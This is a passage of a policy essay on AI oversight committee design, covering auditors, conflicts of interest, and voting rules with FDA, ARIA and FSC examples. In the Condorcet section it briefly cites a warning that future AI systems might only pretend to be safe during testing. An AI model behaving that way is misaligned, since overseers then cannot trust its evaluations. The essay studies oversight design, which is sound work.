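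The problem of fees remains if each lab chooses its own outside auditor, because a lab could drop an auditor that kept finding faults, and the other auditors would notice. The Cato Institute sees the freedom to choose as a strength of the White House accord, because it avoids the drawbacks of government licensing. The Authority could weaken auditors' incentive to go easy on labs by pooling the fees and assigning auditors itself. It would then need fewer testers of its own, although it would still need people who could recognise a bad audit.

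Testers need access to models, which labs currently grant release by release under non-disclosure agreements and can refuse. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting several years of funding and model access into one agreement, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models a lab uses only internally. They also want the body to certify a lab's continuing procedures instead of a model's score on a single day, since models change after testing and the science of measuring them is immature.

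### Meta's case against coordination

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects an industry-wide slowdown (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He argues that trustworthy models will sell better, because users won't want AI agents that disregard their instructions, and that companies are liable for harm their systems cause. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking any other lab to wait.

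In terms of the games described earlier, Zuckerberg thinks a lab does better by being careful, whatever its rivals do. If he's right, labs don't need a committee to make them cooperate. His argument is strongest for faults that customers notice. Customers will complain if an agent deletes their files, but they may never find out if it harms a stranger, and no customer can object when a lab uses a dangerous model internally. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $1 trillion can pay for at most a fifth of a disaster that costs others $5 trillion.

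The Muse delay is evidence that a lab can slow down alone, but it is only one case, described by Meta itself. It doesn't show that Meta would wait if it risked losing the lead by doing so.

Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, but he calls independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wants more of them, from a greater variety of organisations. Meta also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord. He might accept an authority that only certified auditors, but he would oppose one with the power to coordinate a slowdown, as Hassabis proposed. The authority's founders may therefore have to choose between recruiting Meta and having that power.

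### Who would keep the Authority independent?

Smaller companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they should protect, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models answers this only in part. A growing company would be exempt until its models became good enough to compete, and would then face tests its largest rivals had helped design.

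Cohere's later actions fit Gomez's claim that he doesn't oppose common rules in principle. In November it joined Anthropic, OpenAI and seven other AI companies in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits the companies to allow some independent testing and give early warning of danger. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed, and that it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

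Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, partly because officials in Brussels or Tokyo may not trust an industry-funded American body. But they doubt that seats are enough, because even where public members outnumber industry ones, the public members' own interests can shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

China is an even harder case. Hassabis proposes applying the rules to frontier models from any country, but the main penalty is exclusion from the US market, which a Chinese lab that sells mostly elsewhere could ignore.

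Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, worries more about the White House than about industry. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president can control every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A body under the SEC or the Treasury would therefore answer to an official the president can dismiss. Gadinis would prefer a private board that writes a standard, with auditors who check each lab against it.

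His model is international accounting. The profession set up a standards committee in 1973 and ran it itself until 2001, when it became independent of the industry that paid for it. Board members left their firms, worked full-time and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

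It is encouraging that the accounting club reformed, but the Standards Authority may find it hard to do so the same way. By Gadinis's own account, the club reformed because the SEC refused to recognise its rules until it did. The Standards Authority would also start as a club, but with the federal plan stalled, no regulator is ready to withhold recognition. Reforming on accounting's timetable might also be too slow, given that Hassabis expects human-level AI within a few years.

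Other critics want the government to have the final word. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that developers have weakened their own safety commitments over the past year. It accepts that the labs' expertise should inform the rules, but wants a government authority to set them and make them mandatory. Gadinis would presumably reply that such an authority's policies would shift with the president's. But his own design needs something to make labs submit to the audits, and ARI has the stronger argument here, because a private board could write excellent standards and still have no way to make a lab follow them.

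### What can 174 advisers do?

The EU's Advisory Forum has the broadest membership of these bodies. The European Commission appointed its 174 members on 1 June 2026 from more than 700 applications. The AI Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and large companies. It also gives permanent seats to the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and to three European standards organisations.

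A group of 174 members can't negotiate in one room. If each member spoke for three minutes, a single round would take almost nine hours, and the Act requires only two meetings a year. The group also couldn't safely examine a lab's unreleased model. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 83 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a group of ten.

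Size does help with consultation. A large forum is more likely to include someone who can spot that a draft rule would be unworkable for hospitals, for example, or easy for a large developer to evade. It is also hard for one company to capture, since a lab would have to win over 87 other appointees to get a simple majority. The Commission must consult the Advisory Forum when it drafts common specifications, the technical rules it can issue where suitable standards are missing.

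Sub-groups, which the Act allows, will probably do most of the detailed work. Influence then depends on who joins a sub-group and who writes its first draft, and a company with full-time policy staff can volunteer for more of that work than a small charity. The Commission also keeps control of the agenda, because the Advisory Forum prepares opinions when the Commission or the board of member states asks for them.

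The scientific panel is smaller and can prompt action more directly. Its members must be independent of AI providers, so labs have no seats on it. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level, it can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but it may also decide to do nothing.

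## Who should sit on the committee?

The EU keeps lab employees off its scientific panel, while Hassabis's standards body would probably give labs seats on its board. Whether labs should have seats depends on the committee's job. Judging whether a model is safe to release takes technical knowledge and a willingness to deliver bad news, which favours independent experts. Lab representatives are better placed to get competing labs to agree on a common rule, because they know what their own lab would accept and can commit the lab to it. A committee that does both jobs will probably need both kinds of members, though not all of them need a vote.

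*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is the fullest existing guide to membership. It covers boards attached to one company, so it doesn't address how many seats competing labs should get. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier draw on only a handful of real boards, including Meta's, Google's and Axon's, and don't test whether any feature makes a board work better. Most of their recommendations therefore rest on argument, sometimes with an example.

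### How much will a biased adviser reveal?

Lab employees know the most about frontier models and also have the most to lose from restrictions. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced economists' standard model of this problem. In the model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, wants a somewhat different decision, and can say anything without penalty. The decision-maker knows about the bias and allows for it.

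Suppose an AI model's danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the committee wants restrictions that match the danger exactly. A lab's expert knows the danger but wants restrictions 0.1 lower. If the committee believed the expert's number, the expert would understate the danger by 0.1. The committee would learn to add 0.1 back, the expert would understate the danger further, and the expert's exact numbers would soon be uninformative.

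A vaguer statement can still be believable. Suppose the expert says only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The committee then sets restrictions at the middle of the stated range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". An expert who knows the danger is exactly 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, halfway between the two, and so likes both equally. If the danger is lower, the expert prefers the response to "below", and if it is higher, the response to "above", so the expert has no reason to lie.

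If the expert's bias is 0.1 and each side's loss is proportional to the square of the error, the expert can credibly report at most two categories of danger. This advice cuts the committee's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, but the committee still can't tell a danger of 0.1 from one of 0.6. A bias of 0.05 allows three categories, while a bias of 0.25 or more makes the expert's advice worthless.

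*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second adviser, who also knows the truth and speaks after the first. If both are biased in the same direction, the committee does no better than it would by hearing only the less biased one. If their biases are opposed and not too extreme, hearing both helps, because each has a reason to expose distortions that favour the other. One round of advice still doesn't reveal everything the advisers know, but allowing a rebuttal can bring it all out.

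This suggests that a committee considering a rule that burdens every lab would learn more from one well-informed critic than from a third lab. But if the committee is deciding whether to delay one lab's release, a rival lab might gain from the delay and could serve as the critic.

The argument for seating critics depends on them knowing what the lab knows. Outside critics rarely see an unreleased AI model, so a lab can understate the model's danger and no one can contradict it. A committee that seats critics without giving them access gets little of the benefit. But the theoretical model is too pessimistic about advisers, because a lab can hand over test results and logs for others to check, and a committee can punish an adviser it catches lying.

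Krishna and Morgan also assume a neutral decision-maker who listens to both sides. A committee made up only of labs and their critics has no such person, and its members may trade favours. It needs independent members who decide after hearing the others.

### What did ties to drug companies do to votes?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs. Many of these experts have received money from drug companies, and they vote on the record, so researchers can check whether the money is connected to their votes. The votes are better evidence of how members behave than of what the FDA does. The agency doesn't always follow its committees, as Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, though it also pays attention to their discussions.

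*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined transcripts of 221 meetings held by 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter declared a financial conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but members rarely had to withdraw. Of 76 yes-or-no votes on particular drugs, 23 were not unanimous and took place at meetings where a voter had a conflict. In those 23 votes, people with a tie to any affected company were about 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting who had no ties.

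People with ties to a competitor were 20 per cent more likely to vote for the drug, which is odd because a competitor would presumably prefer the FDA to reject it. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could be used to test this. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people who take money from any drug company may be friendlier to the industry.

Removing everyone with a conflict of interest would not have reversed any result, but it would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Part of the shift in margins is arithmetic, since removing three people from a 12–0 vote cuts the margin by three, whatever their motives. But financial ties can matter in close votes. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which was outside the study's sample, 93 per cent of the votes by people who had taken consulting fees from the makers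 favoured the drugs, compared with 56 per cent of the votes by people without conflicts. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Pham-Kanter (2014) had far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She estimated how each kind of tie changes the odds that a member votes for the sponsor, the company whose product is under review. The last column below converts her odds ratios into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

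| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with no ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (could easily be chance) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Several things could explain why exclusive ties seem to matter more. A member paid by both a sponsor and its competitors has interests that partly cancel out, since a new drug may take sales from older ones. Someone with several clients also has less to lose by annoying one of them. Or the votes may differ for reasons other than the money. Companies probably invite people who already like their products onto their advisory boards, while experts whom several companies want to hire may have stronger reputations to protect.

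The difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could also easily be chance. On a rough calculation from Pham-Kanter's published figures, treating the two estimates as independent, the gap is less than one standard error. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative link under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their ties did.

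For AI, Pham-Kanter's result is a reason to worry most about members who depend on a single lab, at least when the committee is judging that lab's model. The result is much less reassuring about members with ties to several labs when the committee is considering a rule for all labs. A consultant to four labs has no favourite among them, but all four may dislike an expensive testing rule. Bias may also influence AI committees more, because their members usually won't have evidence as informative as a large clinical trial.

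### How many votes should labs have?

Even a few lab representatives can greatly affect a committee's decisions. Suppose a committee of 15 decides by simple majority, and each independent member sides with the labs 30 per cent of the time, regardless of what the others do. If all 15 members are independent, the labs win about 5 per cent of votes. If three members are lab representatives who always vote together, the labs win 28 per cent, and with five they win 62 per cent. Labs will sometimes disagree with each other, which weakens the bloc, but they are most likely to agree on the rules that would burden them all.

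Labs may refuse to take part if they can't vote. This is a serious problem for a voluntary committee, which might do well to give them three votes in 15, but a committee with legal powers wouldn't need to. The FDA's committees include an industry member who can speak but not vote. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggest something similar for a United Nations panel on AI. People with current industry ties couldn't join the main expert committee, but they would have their own advisory council and could fill up to three places in each working group of 15 to 20. If its members agreed unanimously, the industry council could also add a footnote to the panel's annual report, which would let readers see where the labs disagreed.

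Civil society members need checking for financial ties too. FDA committees normally include one patient representative and one consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz looked at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022 and searched for the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one of the two was active in a group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 per cent the money came from the company whose product was under review. Members often didn't mention the connection at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether it changed any votes. Still, an AI committee that asked only about personal income wouldn't learn that a campaigner's organisation depends on grants from an AI lab.

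### ARIA's chair and the limits of recusal

Checks at appointment can't catch conflicts of interest that begin later. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with British public money. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. The science minister later told Parliament that the department had agreed terms in August under which Clifford could keep both roles (McDonald, 2026). He would withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would keep ARIA's information from being used to Anthropic's advantage.

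The job became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the combination a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government thought any conflict was too large for recusal to solve. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. According to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

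McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November to allow a handover, on stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time. He also had to leave discussions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic, even indirectly. McDonald's letter doesn't describe a conflict that would be too large for recusal to manage.

The stricter wording better reflects how far Anthropic's interests extend, but it would be unworkable on an oversight committee. Nearly everything the committee discussed would affect Anthropic, so a member who worked there would spend most meetings outside the room. Recusal works for someone with an occasional conflict, such as a professor who once advised a lab on a single product. ARIA's chair had more unconflicted work than a member of an AI committee would, because ARIA funds research in many fields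 and doesn't oversee labs.

Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) what thought the department had given to how the conflict would look to Parliament and the public. The MPs who wrote to the government didn't accuse Clifford of misusing his position. Appearances matter for an oversight committee too, since labs are unlikely to show their secrets to someone they suspect of working for a rival.

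A member might also start favouring a lab while hoping for a job there. The FDA requires its advisers to declare financial interests that they are still negotiating. An AI committee could likewise require members to report job talks with a lab immediately and to resign if they accept an offer. It could also bar them from working for any lab for a year or two after they leave the committee, though this would put off some good candidates.

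### Would strict rules leave too few experts?

The people who understand frontier models best often work for the labs, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule could produce an independent committee that doesn't know what to ask. Something like this seems to have happened at the FDA. The average expertise of its committees fell sharply after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with financial conflicts, according to *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, the working paper behind Cooper and Golec's article. An earlier FDA meeting on whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart went ahead without a cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

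Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic. Seven of the 16 committees they studied kept the rate of conflicts at 20 per cent or less, which suggested to them that the FDA could find enough unconflicted experts if it tried hard. But the rate ranged from 10 per cent on the committee for reproductive health drugs to 51 per cent on the one for anaesthetics, and some fields may have fewer unconflicted experts to choose from. Frontier AI is probably one of the harder fields, because few people outside the labs have trained a frontier model, whereas universities are involved in many drug trials.

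The objection is therefore a good reason to let people with lab ties attend meetings, but a weaker reason to give them votes. A committee can require a lab's engineers to answer questions, and it can hire its own technical staff. It can also recruit former lab employees, whom Morse and colleagues would allow onto their expert committee. Anyone who still held shares in a lab would have to sell them to count as independent. Former employees' knowledge will go out of date, so the committee would need to keep recruiting people who left recently.

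The voting members still need to understand enough to notice an evasive answer. On a committee of 15, three or four people with recent experience of building or testing large models might be enough, if they don't all come from the same lab and the other members respect their judgement.

### Size, terms, appointments and pay

Schuett and colleagues cover the remaining choices in more detail, though the evidence behind their recommendations is thin.

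| Choice | What Schuett and colleagues recommend | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| First members | A formation committee with enough time and expertise chooses them | Argument, and the collapse of Google's council |
| Later members | The board chooses them | Argument; Meta's board does this |
| Removal | Only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for a substantive decision | Argument |
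| Size | More members if there are more cases | Argument; most existing boards have 10 to 20 members |
| Working hours | More if cases are complex and the stakes are high | Argument |
| Pay | Full-time members need proper pay | Argument |
| Funding | Indirect, so the company can't use it as leverage | Argument; Meta pays into a trust several years ahead |

They point out that a larger board can handle more cases and include more kinds of people, but members of a smaller one can talk and agree more easily. A single member's conflict of interest also does more damage on a small board. The FDA partly avoids this problem by inviting outside consultants to vote at particular meetings. The median meeting in Lurie and colleagues' sample had nine committee members and four consultants. An AI committee of a dozen could similarly bring in virologists when assessing whether a model could help someone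 make a biological weapon. But whoever chose the virologists could influence the result, so the committee, not the lab under review, should choose them.

Schuett and colleagues don't recommend a term length. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can be reappointed twice, and Morse and colleagues propose renewable two-year terms. Short terms keep a committee's knowledge fresh, which matters in AI, but a member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Limiting members to a single five-year term would remove that incentive. If three of 15 seats were filled each year, someone who gained control of appointments would need three years to replace a majority.

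A board that chooses its own members is harder for a company to capture, but it can entrench a bad first selection. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful board would itself need oversight, and leave the question open. A committee covering several labs could instead split the appointments among several bodies. For instance, the government, a national academy of science and a group of civil society organisations might each choose five of the 15 members, so that none controlled a majority. The three would have to coordinate enough that one of them didn't choose all the technical experts. Drawing some members by lottery would further reduce the appointers' influence.

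Pay affects who can afford to serve. Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 in a year with the usual two meetings. That is reasonable for occasional advice, but someone who spent half their time examining unreleased models would need another income, possibly from a company with an interest in the result. Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time and reportedly earn six figures.

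Schuett and colleagues think only the company or philanthropists could plausibly fund a board attached to one company. A committee that covers several labs could charge them all a levy, so that no single lab could threaten its budget. The labs might still cut the budget together after a decision they all disliked, so a formula should set the levy several years in advance. The cost to the labs would be small. Meta's board has an annual budget of $20 million, which six labs could cover by paying about $3.3 million each.

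## Which voting rule best serves safety?

Suppose a committee of five votes on whether an AI model is safe to release. Each member judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous, and their mistakes are unrelated. The committee can fail by releasing a dangerous model or by blocking a safe one, and the number of votes it requires for release changes the chance of each.

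| Votes needed to release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

Suppose also that one model in ten is dangerous. Requiring four votes instead of three changes the outcome only when the vote is 3–2 in favour, which happens with 31 per cent of safe models and 13 per cent of dangerous ones. Since there are nine safe models for each dangerous one, the stricter rule blocks 21 safe models for every dangerous one it stops. By the same arithmetic, requiring five votes instead of four blocks another 114 safe models for every extra dangerous one.

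If each of the committee's five members is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a simple majority is best when releasing a dangerous model is less than 21 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Four votes are best when it is between 21 and 114 times as bad, and unanimity is best between 114 and 622. Above 622, even a 5–0 vote doesn't justify release, and the committee needs better evidence. A model that might make fraud slightly easier probably belongs in the first range, while one that might help someone start a pandemic is far above 622.

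### When do more members help?

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. His jury theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that all members have the same better-than-even chance of being right, make independent errors, and vote for what they believe. Then the majority in a group of three or more (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

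If members are right 70 per cent of the time, the majority on a committee of five is right 84 per cent of the time, and the majority on a committee of 15 is right 95 per cent of the time. But if members are right 40 per cent of the time, the majority on a committee of 15 is right only 21 per cent of the time.

Adding members can also backfire under a high supermajority. If release needs three quarters of the votes, a committee of 15 needs 12 votes and passes a safe model 30 per cent of the time, while a committee of 100 does so only about 16 per cent of the time. On average, 70 per cent of members recognise a safe model as safe, and a larger committee's vote is less likely to rise far enough above that average to reach three quarters.

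Independent errors are the hardest condition for an AI committee to meet, because its members will often rely on the same test results. Schuett and colleagues warn that future systems might only pretend to be safe during testing. If a flawed test misled every member in one case out of ten, the committee could be right at most 90 per cent of the time, however many members it had. A second evaluator using different methods would then help more than adding ten members.

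Members may also all be wrong because someone has bribed or pressured them. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that if judges can be influenced this way, a unanimous verdict may deserve less trust than one with some dissent. It gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

This can happen with the five-member committee. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a lab has captured all five members, who then approve anything. A model that passes 4–1 is dangerous about 7 per cent of the time, but one that passes 5–0 is dangerous about 20 per cent of the time, because a captured committee never has a dissenter. A unanimous vote on a risky model could reasonably trigger an outside check, though it would be strange to reject a model because everyone approved it.

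### How unanimity can cause both kinds of error

Condorcet assumed that members vote for what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied jurors who instead consider when their vote would change the verdict. In their model, requiring unanimity to convict can lead to a high chance of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

The same reasoning applies to a committee that must be unanimous to release a model. Suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous, and that all five members think releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. They therefore want to release a model if the chance that it is safe exceeds 90 per cent. Now consider a member whose own evidence is alarming:

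1. Her vote matters only if the other four approve, because a single objection from anyone else blocks the model anyway.
2. If the others vote according to their evidence, four approvals are a strong sign of safety. Combined with her own alarming evidence, they put the chance that the model is safe at 99 per cent.
3. This is above 90 per cent, so she does better to approve, despite what she has seen.
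4. The other members can reason the same way. But if everyone always approved, the approvals would reveal nothing, and her own evidence would put the chance of safety at only 79 per cent. She should then object.
5. The stable result lies in between. Members with reassuring evidence always approve, and members with alarming evidence approve 58 per cent of the time.

Under simple majority, her vote matters when the others are split 2–2. Those votes cancel out, so she does best to follow her own evidence. The table compares the two rules when members vote strategically.

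| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| All of 5 | 18% | 49% |
| Majority of 15 | 5% | 5% |
| All of 15 | 21% | 48% |

Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that many other rules, including simple majority, lead committees to release far fewer dangerous models and block far fewer safe ones than unanimity does. Under unanimity, a larger committee also releases dangerous models more often than a smaller one.

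The result depends on how cautious the members are. If they thought releasing a dangerous model was more than 114 times as bad as blocking a safe one, a member with alarming evidence would object even if she knew the other four had approved. Above that threshold, unanimity is also the best rule. In this example, unanimity gives members a reason to vote against their evidence only if it is stricter than the rule they would have chosen. So the danger is greatest when a founder imposes unanimity on members who are less worried than the founder.

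### Do people really vote this way?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave groups of three or six people a jury-like decision. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others a unanimous vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But the groups did better than the theory suggests, with fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

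Small departures from the theory might explain the difference. If members with alarming evidence in the AI example approved 40 per cent of the time instead of 58, the chance that all five approve a dangerous model would fall from 18 to 7 per cent. The chance of blocking a safe model would rise from 49 to 63 per cent. Unanimity may therefore protect people from dangerous models better than the theory implies, but it still makes safe ones difficult to release.

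Most real committees talk before they vote. Guarnaschelli and colleagues simulated this with a non-binding practice vote. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules, with and without discussion among participants. Members' interests aligned in some groups and conflicted in others. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different outcomes. Discussion made those differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule, largely because people shared what they knew.

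This suggests that a founder should worry less about the exact threshold and more about whether members tell each other the truth. But AI oversight committees may not behave like Goeree and Yariv's groups. Participants in the experiment had no trade secrets to protect and no employer who would read the minutes, and they could talk for free. In a later experiment where communication had a price, the voting rules again produced different results, and people kept communicating a lot only when they needed unanimity.

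A strict voting rule can be useful because it forces members to keep talking. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can approve, reject or continue gathering information, and stops only when enough members agree on an answer. In this model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while simple majority is more vulnerable to impatient members. On a committee of five, two members who want a quick release need one more vote under simple majority, but two more if the threshold is four.

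But their committee has no deadline, while Hassabis's proposal allows at most 30 days for review. If a lab could go ahead after the 30 days, members who wanted the release could get it by prolonging the discussion.

### How a small change can make seats worthless

The examples so far treat members as individuals who want the right answer. If constituencies vote as blocs, the threshold also determines how much power each bloc has. For example, a committee might have four lab seats, three expert seats and two government seats.

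The Banzhaf index measures how often a bloc's votes are decisive. For each bloc, it counts the combinations of blocs that can pass a motion but would fail if that bloc switched sides. A bloc's share of power is its count divided by the total for all blocs. With a threshold of six, for example, a motion can pass with the votes of labs and experts, labs and government, or all three blocs. The labs are decisive in every combination, while the experts and the government are decisive in one each, so the labs have three fifths of the power.

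| Votes needed, out of 9 | Who can pass a motion | Labs | Experts | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two blocs | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 6 | Labs with either other bloc | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | Labs with experts | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | Only all three together | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At a threshold of five, labs have twice as many seats as the government but no more power. Raising the threshold to six gives the labs a veto, because the other two blocs have only five votes between them. At seven, the government's two seats no longer affect the outcome, because a motion passes if and only if the labs and experts both support it.

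From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg's vote in the council of the European Economic Community could never decide whether a proposal from the Commission passed. The six members had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, with Luxembourg holding the single vote, and a proposal from the Commission needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg could make the difference only if the other five countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

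The index measures only relative power. Each bloc has a third of that power whether a motion needs five votes or eight, but motions are much harder to pass when they need eight. The three blocs can vote yes or no in eight combinations. A motion passes in four of them if it needs five votes, and in only one if it needs eight.

Banzhaf's method also treats every combination of votes as equally likely and assumes that blocs never split. If the three experts voted separately, each as likely to say yes as no, the government would be decisive three eighths of the time at a threshold of seven. A founder should calculate voting power both ways, because no one knows in advance how often the experts will vote together.

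### One chamber per constituency

Some organisations count each stakeholder group's votes separately. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, and within each chamber, members from the global North and South have equal weight. A motion passes only if all three chambers agree, according to *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting*, by the campaign group Earthsight.

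The fixed shares stop any side from gaining votes by recruiting members. If 500 timber companies joined the economic chamber, they would dilute each other's votes and leave the other chambers' shares unchanged. An AI committee might need similar protection if it let in hundreds of start-ups that depended on the large labs' models.

The drawback is that a small minority can block a motion. If a chamber's agreement means a simple majority of its votes, half of one chamber (one sixth of the total vote) can stop a motion that everyone else supports. If FSC instead counted all votes together and required two thirds to pass a motion, opponents would need more than a third to block it.

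Earthsight says that critics inside and outside the industry have accused wood companies of organising to veto the most important changes. But in the same article, Earthsight objects to the 2022 Bali assembly's decision to reverse FSC's policy on turning forests into timber plantations. So the chambers could agree on a major, controversial change, though not one Earthsight wanted. Earthsight is a critic of FSC, and a few contested motions can't show how often the chambers reach deadlock. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists the motions that passed, failed or never came to a vote at the 2025 assembly. A motion that never came to a vote may have lacked the support to pass, even if no chamber formally vetoed it.

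Chambers also create arguments about who belongs where. One motion in 2025 concerned how to assign new members to chambers, and another would have added a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed to let members submit the fourth-chamber motion during the assembly, when the rules barred all other new motions. A new chamber gives a neglected group power, but it can make agreement harder. If each chamber independently had a 70 per cent chance of supporting a motion, three chambers would all support it 34 per cent of the time, and four would all support it 24 per cent of the time.

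If all three constituencies on the nine-member AI committee had to agree, two of the four lab representatives could block any decision. Requiring agreement from only two of the three would still prevent any one constituency from outvoting another on its own, but none would have a veto. Labs might refuse to join a voluntary body on those terms. FSC has a similar problem because it needs timber companies to choose certification.

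FSC's chambers are also a better model for writing rules than for reviewing releases. FSC reports that members voted on 36 motions at its 2025 assembly. An assembly that meets every three years can adopt a general testing standard, but a lab could release several generations of models before the next meeting.

### Should stopping be easier than releasing?

A high voting threshold makes the default outcome more likely, meaning whatever happens if the committee fails to agree. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a majority or quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part) could bias a board towards inaction. For an AI committee, inaction can allow a model's release if members must vote to stop it, or block the release if they must vote to approve it.

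Suppose a committee has four lab, three expert and two government seats, and needs six votes to make a decision. If a lab needs the committee's permission to release a model, the expert and government members can block the release together, because the labs have only four votes. If the lab can release the model unless the committee objects, those same five members are one vote short of stopping it. A committee founder who wants caution should therefore require permission for risky releases, and avoid requiring a supermajority to stop one.

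How a committee counts its majority also matters. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board can calculate it from all its members or only from those present. Meta's Oversight Board uses those present. On a committee of 15 with a quorum of eight, five members could then approve a model's release, whereas a majority of all members would take eight. Proxy votes are another risk. FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) let one member vote on behalf of up to five others, which works in a large assembly. On a committee of 15, a member with five proxies would control 40 per cent of the votes. Meta's board doesn't allow proxy votes.

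A committee that uses a permission rule must still choose a threshold. Requiring four votes out of five lets any two members stop a release, and in the first example this blocks nearly half of safe models. Some of those mistakes would also harm safety, since a new model may fix flaws in the one people already use.

A temporary hold could largely avoid this drawback. Suppose the committee releases a model immediately if at least four of its five members approve, and otherwise orders more testing and then decides by simple majority. If the extra tests raise each member's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent, and the new errors are unrelated to the old ones, the committee releases only 4 per cent of dangerous models. It delays 47 per cent of safe models but permanently blocks less than 0.5 per cent.

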